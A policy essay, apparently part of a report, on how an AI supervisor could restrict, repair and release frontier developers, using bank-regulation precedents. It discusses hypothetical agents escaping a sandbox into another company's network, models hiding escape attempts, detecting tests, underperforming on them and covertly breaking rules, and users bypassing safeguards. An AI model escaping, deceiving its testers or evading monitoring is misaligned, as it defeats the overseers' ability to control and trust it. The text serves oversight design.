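> On receiving this order, Developer A shall block all transfers of Model S's weights out of its data centres. Within 24 hours, it shall give the supervisor a sworn list of every copy. Within seven days, it shall encrypt one copy and one backup under the shared keys described in Annex 1, move them to machines the supervisor has inspected, and destroy all other copies in front of inspectors. Nobody may run, copy or alter Model S except for a test or repair approved in writing by at least two of Developer A, the supervisor and the court's specialist. No military, intelligence or police agency may hold a key or use the model. The supervisor shall send a log of every use to the court and to the inspector general each month. This order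 expires after 90 days unless the court renews it.

The inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, is included because a judge may miss odd entries in a technical log. The ban on military and police use would frustrate officials who hoped to study a powerful model. But they could still buy access to other models on ordinary terms, and the ban would make it easier for a court to believe the government took this one for safety.

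## Setting the conditions for lifting restrictions

Developer A's custody order lasts 90 days unless the court renews it, and the judge will need a basis for deciding whether to renew it. Bank agencies start from a recovery plan that the bank has to write.

### What a bank has to promise

The U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title requires an undercapitalised bank to file a capital restoration plan. The plan must set out how the bank will rebuild its capital, the capital level it will reach each year, the activities it will carry on and how it will comply with restrictions in the meantime. The agency may accept the plan only if its assumptions are realistic, it is likely to succeed and it would not appreciably increase the bank's risks.

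The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013) sets out the rules of the OCC, which supervises national banks. A bank normally has 45 days to file its plan. The OCC then has 60 days to approve or reject it, unless it extends the deadline. If the OCC rejects the plan, the bank faces the harsher rules for significantly undercapitalised banks until the OCC approves a new one. A bank also faces these rules if it files no plan or fails in any material respect to carry its plan out. The bank can ask to amend an approved plan but must follow the old version until the OCC agrees.

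Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will follow the plan. The guarantee lasts until the bank has had adequate capital for four consecutive quarters, so the parent stays liable for about a year after the bank recovers. The law caps the liability at 5 percent of the assets the bank had when it became undercapitalised, or the amount needed to restore its capital if that is less. If the bank had $2 billion in assets at that point, the parent would owe at most $100 million.

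An AI supervisor would have to decide on a plan much faster than a bank supervisor does, because a bank can wait 105 days for a decision, while the halt order drafted for Developer A expires after 45 days. Alphabet could guarantee that Google DeepMind would get the staff and computing power its plan called for, but a developer without a parent company would have to deposit money instead. No deposit could cover the damage from a catastrophe, so its purpose would be to get the repairs done.

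An AI developer also has no capital ratio to target in its plan. The nearest precedent is a bank that the OCC has downgraded for an unsafe practice. If that bank has to file a plan, it must describe how it will correct the practice.

### Why a passed test is weaker than restored capital

Capital absorbs a loss even if nobody foresaw the cause, but a passed test shows only that a model behaved well in the conditions the testers chose. The model may also have recognised that it was in a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules covertly, and its rate of doing so in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But they also found that models misbehaved less when they reasoned that someone was testing them, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

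An AI model could pass its tests by behaving differently when it detects them. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for an AI model is to examine logs of its ordinary work as well as its test results.

A fix can also work only on the test. If Developer A trains its successor model on the scenarios that exposed a fault, the successor will probably pass those scenarios even if the fault remains elsewhere. The draft consent order guards against this by requiring the monitor to use methods the company hasn't seen.

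The right evidence depends on the fault:

| Fault | Evidence that it is fixed | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|
| An open network connection | Inspectors trace every route out, and outside specialists fail to escape | A route nobody listed |
| A model that looks for ways to escape | Fewer attempts in hidden tests and in logs of ordinary work | A model that hides its attempts |
| Safeguards that users can get around | Testers who haven't seen the fix fail with new attacks, and harmless requests still get answers | An attack nobody has invented yet |
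| Weak protection of weights | Specialists fail to steal a dummy file, and months of access logs show no intruder | A thief who is already inside and waiting |
| Managers who ignore alarms | They respond properly to unannounced drills and real alarms over several months | Managers who behave well only while the monitor is there |

The evidence for the first fault is the strongest, because a model can't make a disconnected cable look connected or the reverse. If a developer can fix a problem either by retraining the model or by changing the machines around it, the supervisor should ask for the change to the machines first.

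AI agents can produce some evidence far more quickly than a bank can. A supervisor would need about 300,000 hours of work without an escape to be 95 percent confident that agents escape less than once in 100,000 hours. With 10,000 agents running at once, that would take 30 hours. But the test would cover only the kinds of task the testers chose, and an agent could still escape during an unusual one.

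### Attacking a safety case

Developer A has to connect its evidence to a claim about what will happen if the supervisor lifts the restriction. A safety case makes this connection by dividing the claim into smaller ones and supporting each with evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases have become prominent in leading developers' policies, and tries to improve these safety cases with methods from industries that have used them for longer.

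OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, during its second training pause. It wrote developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A supervisor should therefore expect a developer's first safety cases to have gaps.

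Suppose Developer A wants to restart training its successor model after the agents' escape. It might make its case with three claims: that the agents have no route to the internet, that monitoring will stop any agent that finds one, and that the successor isn't skilled enough to get past both.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt part of a safety case. The reviewers in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) looked for defeaters by reviewing those from an earlier case, brainstorming as a group and noting problems as they drafted their own case. They found that many defeaters would be fatal to a case that relied only on a model's inability to do harm, but mattered less when the case also relied on controls. They saw good reason to drop the inability argument altogether.

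A reviewer of Developer A's case should challenge the third claim first, because the successor has already escaped once and may score below its ability on a test. The reviewer should then check whether the other two claims depend on each other. If one escape attempt in 100 gets past the network barrier, and monitoring misses one in 20 of those, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds. But if the barrier and the monitoring run on the same service, a single fault could disable both, and the true success rate could be as high as one in 100.

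Some doubts will remain after any review, and the reviewers in the 2026 paper warn against treating an open defeater as proof that a case will fail. The supervisor should list each remaining doubt and the restriction that covers it until someone resolves the doubt.

### A remediation plan for Developer A

The plan below counts its days from the halt order. The left column could serve as a template for other developers.

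| Part | Developer A's plan |
|---|---|
| Fault | Agents running on Model S left the test environment and entered another company's network. |
| Cause | The service that downloads software for the agents had an unguarded connection to the internet. |
| Fix | Close the connection. Block every outgoing route that staff have not approved. Install an automatic stop that runs on separate machines. |
| Evidence | Inspectors' map of every route. Two weeks of failed breakout attempts. 300,000 agent-hours without an escape. Twenty staged escapes, each stopped within one minute. |
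| Testers | Outside specialists whom the supervisor chooses and pays from Developer A's fees. The monitor keeps some tests secret. |
| Milestones | Day 7: Developer A files this plan. Day 14: the supervisor accepts or rejects it, and Developer A finishes the fix. Day 28: breakout tests end. Day 35: the supervisor decides whether training may resume. |
| Staged relief | Day 35: training resumes without internet access. After 30 days without an escape: staff may use Model S on approved tasks. After 90 days: the remaining limits on internal access end. |
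| Setbacks | After any escape, Developer A stops all agents and returns to the previous stage until the monitor has found the cause. |
| Guarantee | Developer A deposits $100 million. It loses the money if it misleads the monitor, and otherwise gets it back after four quarters without a breach. |

Developer A should close the connection on the first day without waiting for anyone to approve the plan. Permission should cover only the version of the successor that the specialists tested and the further training the plan describes. The company has to repeat the relevant tests if it gives the model new tools.

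The cause matters most because everything below it in the table depends on it. If the supervisor later finds that the successor had learned to search for openings, closing one connection would not be enough, and Developer A would have to file a new plan.

### How the June 2026 controls ended

Commerce's order of 12 June against Anthropic applied "until further notice", according to News Times. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed the government's security concerns. A company can't plan around a condition like that unless it knows exactly what the concerns are.

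There seem to have been at least two problems. One was that Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The other, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), was that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A better classifier could address the first problem, while the second called for better vetting of customers.

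The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Releasing the model with fewer safeguards first makes sense if the main concern was who used the models, since Lutnick had approved every institution on the list. He cited "significant progress" and "appropriate safeguards" but didn't describe either. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that the other requirements stayed in force until further notice. Axios reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

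On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to Anthropic's commitments and a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. According to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

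Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. It promised the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials about significant bypasses of safeguards, set aside computing for joint research and work towards a voluntary industry standard. But it didn't specify how many days of access officials would get, how quickly it would report a bypass or how much computing it would provide. The June executive order allows up to 30 days of access before a release to trusted partners, but this is voluntary (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

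Compared with Developer A's plan, the published terms contain one measured result. Anthropic reported that in over 99 percent of cases, its new classifier blocked the technique Amazon had found. Because this test used the same technique that exposed the fault, the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks other techniques. Even with this technique, if 1 percent of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before, but the company gave no figure.

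CAISI checked the safeguards, which is better than relying on the developer alone. But according to Anthropic, CAISI also thought the previous safeguards were very strong. If so, either the original restrictions were too harsh for the fault or CAISI's tests did not measure what worried officials.

Neither Anthropic's commitments nor Lutnick's threat to reimpose controls has a published end date, whereas a bank's parent knows that its guarantee will end after four good quarters. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing controls and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could use Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence. A restriction that continues by informal agreement is hard to challenge because there is no order to appeal against.

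Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a scale for bypasses that could supply some of the missing criteria. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. The June bypass would probably score low on the first measure, because Anthropic found weaker models could do the same things. A supervisor could agree to lift a restriction once no known bypass scored above a set level, provided the supervisor's own testers did the scoring.

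On 3 August, five senators asked the administration for its criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions. They also asked for decision deadlines, ways for companies to fix a problem and a right of appeal, and requested answers within 30 days (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The administration's framework was still secret on 6 October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

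### Lifting too early, or never

Both sides had reasons to settle quickly in June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic had a stock market listing to prepare and federal contracts to protect. The government faced complaints from allies and from more than 100 cybersecurity researchers who said the ban was hampering their defensive work. Nothing suggests that officials lifted the controls too early, since the known bypass appears to have been minor, but outsiders could not have told from the published terms if they had.

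To resist pressure to lift a restriction early, the supervisor should wait until the monitor has confirmed in writing that the developer has met each condition. The supervisor shouldn't accept promises about future conduct in place of a finished repair. The official who decides should have no part in buying the developer's products, and should publish the reasons for the decision, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

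Officials risk less by keeping a restriction too long than by lifting it too early. If they lift it and something goes wrong, people will blame them, whereas an unnecessary extra month mostly hurts the developer and its customers. Wells Fargo expected its growth cap to last about a year, but it lasted more than seven.

Bank rules offer only partial protection. When circumstances change, a bank can ask the OCC to rescind a directive, but the rule sets no deadline for the OCC to reply, and the directive normally stays in force in the meantime. A bank that receives an immediate directive without prior notice has 14 days to appeal, and the OCC has 60 days to consider the appeal. Developer A's halt would expire before an appeal on that timetable ended.

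An AI statute should give every restriction an expiry date. It should also require the supervisor to answer a request to lift a restriction within 10 working days, about half as long as the FDA has to answer a drug company. The developer should be able to appeal the answer to a judge, who would rule before the restriction expires. Once the supervisor has accepted a plan, it should not add conditions unless it finds a new fault, and it should have to justify any new restriction separately.

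The statute also has to specify what happens when the supervisor misses a deadline. A compute cap could lapse, because a few extra weeks of growth are unlikely to cause a disaster. For training halts, withdrawals and custody, the restriction should stay in place and the case should go to a judge within days, because automatic release would be reckless if the model had broken into other companies' networks.

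Developers could exploit expiry dates by withholding records until the restrictions lapsed. The supervisor should therefore be able to pause the countdown while it waits for documents it has requested. Officials could abuse that power by requesting more documents whenever a deadline approached, so the statute should limit them to one pause of 10 days and require a judge's permission for any further pause.

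## Stopping restricted work from moving elsewhere

The longer a restriction on Developer A lasts, the more time its users, staff and business partners have to take the restricted work somewhere else. This leakage can cancel much of an order's benefit even if Developer A obeys it fully. A simple way to measure the loss is:

net effect = direct cut × (1 − share that moves)

If the supervisor suspends a group of Developer A's users and 60 percent of them move to an equally risky rival, the public's exposure to harm from that group falls by only 40 percent.

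The supervisor should multiply the share that moves to a rival by the rival's relative risk. If 60 percent moves and the rival's model does half as much harm with the same users, exposure falls by 70 percent. If the rival's model does twice as much harm because it has no safeguards, exposure rises by 20 percent.

The effect of a suspension also depends on which users move. An office worker may wait for the flagship to come back, but criminals who use it to break into networks have a strong reason to find a substitute. If 60 percent of all suspended users move but 95 percent of the criminals do, the danger from crime falls by only 5 percent.

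### How much lending escaped UK bank rules

The best measurements of leakage come from banking. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) studied banks in the UK between 1998 and 2007. The UK regulator set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it regulated, ranging from 8 to 23 percent, and changed these ratios from time to time. The study included 104 of these banks, some of them UK subsidiaries of foreign banks. It also included 173 UK branches of foreign banks, which followed their home countries' rules, typically a flat 8 percent minimum.

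The researchers first checked that tighter requirements reduced lending. When a bank's minimum ratio rose by a tenth, say from 10 to 11 percent, its lending fell by about 7 percent. Banks with bad loans might have lent less anyway, but the regulator concentrated on how banks were organised and how they reported, and changes in loan losses didn't predict its decisions.

The researchers then compared each foreign branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. When tighter rules cut those banks' lending growth by 1 percent, the branch's lending growth rose by about 3 percent. Branches were much smaller, with average lending of £630 million against £9.5 billion for a regulated bank, but there were more of them:

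leakage = 3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

The branches therefore replaced about a third of the lost lending. Total leakage was probably higher, because some borrowers could also turn to lenders abroad or sell bonds.

Two preliminary findings are useful to anyone drafting an AI order. Foreign banking groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in the UK shifted loans to the affiliate outside the rules more than unrelated banks took over each other's business. Regulated banks did not noticeably lend more when a regulated competitor's requirement rose.

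Aiyar and colleagues warn against applying their figure to other countries, and there is even less reason to expect it to hold for AI. A bank needs to know a borrower before it lends, whereas a company can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. Training a model is harder to move elsewhere than using one, because few places have tens of thousands of spare chips.

### Affiliates, rented chips, copies and staff

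An order that names only Developer A may leave its parent company, subsidiaries and investors free to carry on the work. Some investors are also competitors. The transatlantic think tank CEPA notes that Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Federal court injunctions already bind a company's officers, agents and employees, as well as anyone who knows of the injunction and acts in concert with them. A statute should apply the supervisor's orders to the same groups, to every company under common ownership with the developer, and to anyone who holds a copy of the weights, however small their stake in the developer.

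Developer A could also rent chips abroad, as Chinese companies have done to get around US export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS had long held that renting computing power, like using software remotely, was not an export. US rules therefore did not stop a data centre in a third country from renting a Chinese company chips that needed a licence to be shipped to China.

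A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. A supplier of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, that many H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

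The rule adds together sites that share work over a network, because a customer might otherwise spread a training run over many data centres that are each below the limit. It also applies if an owner buys chips for one purpose and later rents them to a Chinese company. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. But the rule depends on what the supplier knows, so a Chinese company might still rent chips through a front company.

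None of this would stop Developer A from renting chips in Singapore. The rule on remote access targets customers from China and other embargoed countries, and US-headquartered companies do not need the new licences for the five countries if the exporter files reports. A compute cap should therefore count Developer A's computing in every country, and a statute should require cloud companies to report what they rent to the developer.

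A halt can also free chips for someone else. Suppose Developer A gives up the 64,000 rented chips that were training its successor model, and the cloud company rents 48,000 of them to another frontier developer. Three-quarters of the computing has moved. This shift matters mainly if the order was meant to slow the whole industry.

Developer A could also license its successor model to a partner or send the weights to an office abroad. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the government never enforced the framework, and the November rule removed that control. An order should therefore forbid such transfers directly. It should also require existing licensees to stop using the model if the supervisor withdraws it.

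Restricted work is hardest to stop when it moves with departing staff. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and a person who resigns and works independently usually falls outside an injunction against the old employer. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023 shows how quickly a whole team might move to another company. The supervisor can forbid departing staff to take weights, code or data, but they will remember how the model works. This is a bigger problem for a cap that lasts years than for a 45-day halt, since few people will change jobs over a short pause. If a team does move together, the supervisor should find out whether the new employer is restarting the same project.

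### Rival developers and open-weight models

Users can often find a similar model from another US company. Digital Today reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of the hardest hacking tasks on average, and Anthropic's Mythos solved 68.6 percent. An order against only one of those models would have left attackers with a similarly capable alternative, although the two companies' safeguards might have differed.

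Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a more lasting problem because no supervisor can withdraw them. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and, according to TechInformed, later published its weights under a custom licence. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing institutes, jointly examined its hacking ability and published the results within a week of the release in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

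| Test | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Chrome | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results probably overstate how well the models would do against a well-protected company. On the full Chrome benchmark, which gives credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent.

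The gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models may be narrower for real attackers than in the tests. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but a criminal using one of those models has to get past its safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so some criminals could find it more useful than a more capable model that usually refuses.

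The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may lag so far behind at hacking because it was distilled from US models. Safeguards on those models could cause this by blocking the answers a copier would need. If this hypothesis is right, blocking dangerous requests also reduces what rivals can copy.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was the weakest of the three.

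Some US companies, including Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, have already used Chinese open-weight models, though not to escape a restriction. A company that already runs such a model could quickly shift more work to it if Developer A's flagship became unavailable.

### Whether restrictions help China

Imposing restrictions without warning could help Chinese developers. The June order against Anthropic gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that the US government can't switch off. MEXC's *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (2026), a reposted Fortune newsletter, described panic in Europe about dependence on American AI and delight among China's open-source developers.

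*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains why governments that lose access to leading AI models might turn to open-weight ones. Two countries control about 90 percent of the computing used to develop and run frontier AI, and the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. Few governments can afford to build their own, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend hedging with open-weight models and negotiated guarantees of access to American models. They add that relying on open-weight models is politically riskier than people assume.

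CEPA expects Chinese systems to match Fable 5 within months and notes that many have fewer safeguards. If it is right, customers who leave because of an unpredictable order could end up with a riskier model. However, this evidence consists of predictions and reactions rather than counts of customers who left, and the June order lasted only 18 days. The stronger argument is that a company that fears another sudden order may switch suppliers before officials issue one. Even an unused power can therefore cause leakage if companies can't predict when officials will use it.

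Controls on chips have produced a similar dispute. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen China's drive to build AI by deepening the dependence that motivates it. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the United States can't use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading, but can regulate it better at home without stifling competition. But Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that export controls are important to keeping America's technological and security advantages.

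Both sides can be partly right, because chips are much harder to replace than access to a model. A customer who loses Fable 5 can try another model the same day, but a Chinese developer can't quickly replace a data centre full of advanced American chips. Chip controls may still strengthen China's own chip industry over several years, as Sun's argument implies. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), a podcast recorded during the June order, complained that the US had these priorities backwards because Canadians couldn't use the models while chips could still reach China through loopholes.

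Some restrictions are worthwhile even if most dangerous users move to another model, because that model is less capable. Suppose a restriction leads 90 percent of the criminals on Developer A's flagship to switch to an open-weight model that is 40 percent as useful for hacking, and the rest stop. The remaining exposure is 90 percent times 40 percent, or 36 percent of the original, a reduction of 64 percent. Once the open model catches up, the same restriction reduces exposure by only 10 percent.

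AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. If Developer A's flagship is three months old when criminals get around its safeguards, a gap of four to seven months leaves one to four months to prepare. The estimate may be too short for the newest models, because AISI's comparison doesn't show how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. Each time the supervisor renews a restriction on use, it should test whether a downloadable model can now be used to do the same harm. If one can, the restriction may mostly burden lawful users.

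### Matching the remedy to the route

| Route | Main remedy | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates and investors | An order that binds companies under common ownership and everyone who holds the weights | A foreign investor that ignores US orders |
| Rented or overseas computing | A cap that applies in every country, with reports from cloud companies | Chips rented through a front company |
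| Licensed or copied models | A ban on transfers, and checks on accounts that send huge numbers of questions | Copies that someone made before the order |
| Departing staff | A ban on taking files, and notice when a team moves together | What people remember |
| Rival developers | The same restriction on every model that can do the same harm | Models the supervisor hasn't tested |
| Open-weight models | Agreements between regulators before release, and help for defenders | Weights that people have already downloaded |

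The supervisor could add a standard clause to its orders:

> This order binds Developer A, any company that controls it, is controlled by it or shares its owner, and anyone who knows of this order and helps them avoid it. It applies to computing in every country. None of them may give Model S's weights, code or training data to anyone else without written approval. Any company that rents more than 500 chips to Developer A must report the hours to the supervisor each week. Developer A must tell the supervisor within two days if five or more people who worked on Model S leave for the same employer.

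Cloud companies are not parties to Developer A's dispute, so the statute would have to authorise their reporting duty.

The supervisor needs separate orders to restrict rival developers. If criminals use Developer A's flagship model to attack networks, the supervisor should test every comparable model with the same requests and restrict each one that complies. In an emergency, it can restrict Developer A first and extend the order to rivals within, say, 14 days. There is no reason to restrict rivals when the fault is Developer A's alone, such as an unguarded network connection.

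Agreements between regulators can cover companies that a US order doesn't reach. International bank rules now deal with the branch problem through reciprocity. If Britain raises its countercyclical buffer, which is extra capital that banks must hold during a credit boom, other countries' regulators apply the same buffer to their own banks' British lending. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a looser version for AI, in which national bodies such as the EU AI Office would recognise one another's work and use a common report format. The joint tests of Kimi K3 show that two governments can assess a model together quickly. But those governments had no power to stop Moonshot from publishing the model's weights, and an agreement that leaves out China would not give them that power.

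### Which rungs leak most

Withdrawing a model, on the fourth rung of the draft ladder, probably moves the most work elsewhere because every user needs a substitute at once. Limits on outside users or uses, on the third rung, affect fewer people, but they may include criminals who will work hard to find another model. Before ordering either measure, the supervisor should estimate how many dangerous users will move and what their next model will be able to do.

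A release ban pushes less work elsewhere if customers can keep using the old model, though some will leave when a rival releases a better one. Under compute caps and training halts, work moves more slowly, through chips, affiliates and staff. Dismissed managers can take their methods to a rival unless the order bars them from joining one. Requiring safety staff, monitors and limits on internal access pushes the least work elsewhere because it gives customers no reason to leave, although Developer A might move a risky test to an affiliate.

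The formula is a poor guide to custody of weights, because a single missed copy can defeat the whole order.

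## Keeping dependent services running

Most people who have to stop using a withdrawn model have done nothing wrong, and some run services that the public relies on. Bank regulators have long faced a similar problem, because closing a bank could cut customers off from their wages and savings.

### How a failed bank's customers keep their money

The FDIC tries to find a buyer before a bank closes. Officials close the bank on a Friday, transfer its deposits to the buyer over the weekend, and reopen its branches on Monday under the buyer's name. If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it controls, and move the deposits there while it looks for a buyer. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023. By Monday its customers could use all their money through a bridge bank, and First Citizens agreed to buy that bank two weeks later.

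Officials can work this fast because they prepare. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required the largest US banks to write resolution plans, which explain how officials could wind up a bank without stopping the services other people need. A 2016 FDIC rule required banks with at least two million deposit accounts to keep records good enough to calculate within 24 hours how much of each account was insured.

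Regulators can transfer a bank's deposits over a weekend because a dollar in one bank is worth a dollar in another. A firm's prompts don't produce the same answers on another company's model, so nobody could move Developer A's customers to a rival that quickly and expect their software to work. The bridge bank has a closer counterpart in an outside operator who runs an older model after its developer has lost its licence. But a new operator doesn't make a dangerous model safe, a problem that doesn't arise with deposits. Advance planning is the banking practice that applies best to AI, since a supervisor can find out who depends on a model before anything goes wrong.

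### What customers lost in June 2026

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Few of them could have come to rely on it in three days, and they still had Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8.

There is firm evidence of disruption at only a few organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the two models partway through evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the partners that lost access, while Cisco and the security firm Dragos could still use an earlier preview of Mythos. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Bloomberg's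 *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), but the company dropped the suit before any judge assessed that claim.

Some automated systems may have failed without anyone noticing at first. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs the monitoring company APIContext, relays an account from a manager at a large cloud company. Customers had set their software to use Anthropic's newest model automatically, and the software stopped working properly when that model became unavailable. This second-hand account does not include the number of customers affected. Law firms seem to have been almost entirely unaffected because few had put Fable 5 into regular use, according to Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 withdrawal highlights geopolitical risk*.

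People who defend computer systems disagreed about how much they had lost. Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* quotes an open letter from more than 50 security professionals, who complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The signatories conceded that the models were not uniquely good at finding flaws and that many of them used other models every day. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, said in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that companies that panicked over losing Mythos could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on their code and still find plenty of vulnerabilities. The warning that attackers would gain from the suspension is still a prediction, since none of these accounts links a break-in to it.

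Some customers waited longer than 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July but could promise customers using Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds only that access would return "as quickly as possible". ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris objects that the repaired Fable 5's stricter safeguards send routine debugging, much of it defensive, to a weaker model.

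Business customers had almost no claim against Anthropic. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits, without owing anything for the customer's losses. It must only make "reasonable efforts" to give written notice, whereas it must give 30 days' notice to end a contract for its own convenience. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, had indexed the no-liability clause in May, so the clause predates the order. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Forbes, reported partial refunds for individual subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, provided they cancelled by 20 June.

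Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) notes that most agreements with AI suppliers broadly permit suspension for regulatory reasons. Terms.Law, a legal site, suggests a compromise in which the customer stops paying fees during a long government-ordered outage and can eventually leave the contract. That would be fair to both sides, but a hospital whose software has stopped mainly needs a working model, which the compromise doesn't provide.

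### Why switching takes time

Developers write prompts by trial and error for a particular model, and a different model may misread them. They also connect the model to tools such as databases and payment systems, which require requests in a set format. After switching models, developers have to test everything again. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, warns that changing models can alter speed, cost and failure rates even when the code stays the same.

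Getting approvals and settling data terms can take longer than the engineering work of switching models. Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers to check their validation procedures, promises to their own clients, limits on handling data and industry rules before sending work to another model. For example, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. A clinic that had promised patients not to store their data with outside suppliers would have to change that promise before moving to a model with such a rule.

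In a survey by Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, 66 percent of respondents had tried to migrate between AI platforms, and 58 percent of those said the move had failed or had taken significantly more effort than expected. Many companies are trying to avoid this problem by using several suppliers. In a poll of 600 chief information officers for the AI software company Dataiku, 81 percent expected to rely on at least two model providers in 2026. Zapier and Dataiku both profit from customers who want to combine or change models. A firm with a second contract also may not have tested its most important work on the second model.

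Surveys like these don't show how many days a particular firm needs. A security team that wants a model to look for bugs can switch models in an afternoon, as Venables suggests, while a bank that uses one to approve loans may need weeks of testing. A supervisor can get a reliable figure only by having the firm try the switch.

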